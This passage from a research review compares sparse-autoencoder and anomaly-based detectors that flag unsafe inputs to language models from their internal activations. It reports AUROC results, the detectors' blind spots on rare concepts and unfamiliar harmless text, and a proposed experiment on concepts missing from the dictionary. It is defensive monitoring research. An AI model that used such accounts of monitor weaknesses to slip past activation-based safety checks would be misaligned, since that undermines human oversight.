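A different approach models normal text as a set of clusters and flags anything far from all of them. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, use this approach to look for unsafe content without training on unsafe examples. For each input, they take the activation at the last token of the model's response. They fit their detectors on about 206,000 safe examples per model and test whether harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks look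 unusual.

One of their methods, FreqMask-KM, encodes the safe activations with an SAE and groups the codes into clusters. It then keeps the latents most often active on safe text and measures the distance from a new code to the centre of its nearest cluster. Another, LearnedMask-LoRA, adapts the SAE slightly to each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as the score. The table gives mean AUROCs over five models with 8 to 26 billion parameters.

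| Detector | What it reads | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CVDD, an older cluster-based method | original activation | 0.692 |
| The same clustering approach | SAE code | 0.806 |
| Mahalanobis distance | original activation | 0.893 |
| Gaussian mixture, which models several clusters | original activation | 0.903 |
| FreqMask-KM | selected SAE latents | 0.904 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | reconstruction error of the adapted SAEs | 0.909 |

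CVDD was a weak detector on the original activations, and switching to SAE codes raised its score from 0.692 to 0.806. But Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture scored above 0.806 on the original activations, so a good detector doesn't need SAE codes. The best SAE method was only 0.006 ahead of the mixture.

Selecting the most frequent latents separately for each cluster gave a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.904 when every cluster used the same selection. Ignoring most latents helped substantially on the two largest models and made little difference on the other three.

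This selection could make it harder to find rare concepts. FreqMask-KM keeps latents that are common in safe text, so a strong value on a rare one adds nothing to the distance. The detector would exclude a gambling latent that is rare in safe text, even if that latent responded correctly. If the dictionary lacked the concept, it would have no dedicated latent for it.

LearnedMask-LoRA is more encouraging about using reconstruction error as a warning signal. Its score comes from SAEs adapted to particular kinds of safe text, so it could account for some contexts being routinely harder to reconstruct. But the score still measures whether a response resembles the safe examples, and other kinds of harmless text can also differ from them.

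#### Harmless text from a new source

Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of harmless text that were not in the safe training set. Without correction, FreqMask-KM's AUROC on the combined test ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six models. At 0.265, the detector usually ranked a harmless text as more suspicious than an unsafe one.

They corrected the scores with labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. Unsafe texts and new harmless texts tended to fall into different clusters, so adjusting each cluster separately could make one group score as more suspicious and the other as less suspicious. FreqMask-KM then reached AUROCs of 0.962 to 0.986, compared with 0.953 to 0.981 for a supervised linear classifier on the same test.

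The correction is useful in practice because it needs few labels. But adding labels changed the task from detecting unusual texts to identifying which unusual texts were unsafe. Someone with a side-effect probe could similarly label a small sample of hospital reports to learn which kinds the probe tends to miss. An anomaly score without labels would probably flag hospital prose in general.

### Evidence from images

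Results on images are also mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that the comparison with class averages had a mean AUROC of 0.924 with a vision transformer on images of new kinds of subject. The best of seven other methods had 0.894. With an older kind of image model, the lead was only 0.003.

The scores behind these averages vary widely. With the vision transformer, the method scored 0.986 on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the classifier's training photographs, but only 0.726 on a difficult set called SSB-Hard. A good average may therefore be a poor guide to how well the method handles subtle changes, such as one new feature in a familiar-looking image.

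Chhetri and colleagues also selected some medical images that their classifier had labelled confidently even though the expected latents were nearly inactive, and showed them to a clinical expert. Without knowing which images these were, the expert picked them out and noted that they lacked the features shared by the other images. This suggests that inactive latents are a plausible warning sign, but with images selected this way and only one expert reviewing them, the examples don't show how often the warning would be right.

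A comparable warning for text would need a second source for the expected answer, such as a dense probe that flags a side effect when every side-effect latent is inactive. The user would still have to find out which probe is right, and would get no warning when both miss the concept.

### What the detectors had to find

The labels in each experiment determine which kind of warning it tested.

| Study | What the detector had to pick out | Target measured |
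|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues, main tests | stories with typos, poetry and Shakespeare | unfamiliar input |
| Shaheen and Mendelson | text from other collections, topics or kinds of request | unfamiliar input |
| Chen and colleagues | harmful, toxic and adversarial examples | unfamiliar input, as a substitute for unsafe content |
| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (images) | new subjects and altered images | unfamiliar input |
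| Chhetri and colleagues (clinical images) | images from classes unknown to the classifier | unfamiliar input, which also guarantees a wrong answer |

Engels and colleagues are not in the table because they analysed the error without testing a detector. They come closest to studying missing concepts, but they infer them from patterns in the error and have no labels showing which concepts the dictionary lacks.

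None of these experiments compares texts that differ only in whether they contain a concept known to be missing from the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues' tench experiment suggests a way to do this. One could train two SAEs on the same language model with equal amounts of text, removing all mentions of gambling from the text for one SAE and leaving them in for the other.

The test set would contain forum posts about drugs that caused gambling, and similar posts in which the gambling began long before treatment or never occurred. Some posts of each kind would have typos. One would compute the reconstruction error, the energy score and the other signals with both SAEs. A signal that responds to the missing concept should be higher with the first SAE than with the second on posts that mention gambling, whatever its cause, and about the same with both on the other posts. A signal that rises equally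 with both SAEs is responding to something else, such as the typos. To test whether a signal detects the probe's wrong answers, one would also check whether it is higher on posts whose side effects the probe misses than on posts the probe correctly leaves unflagged.
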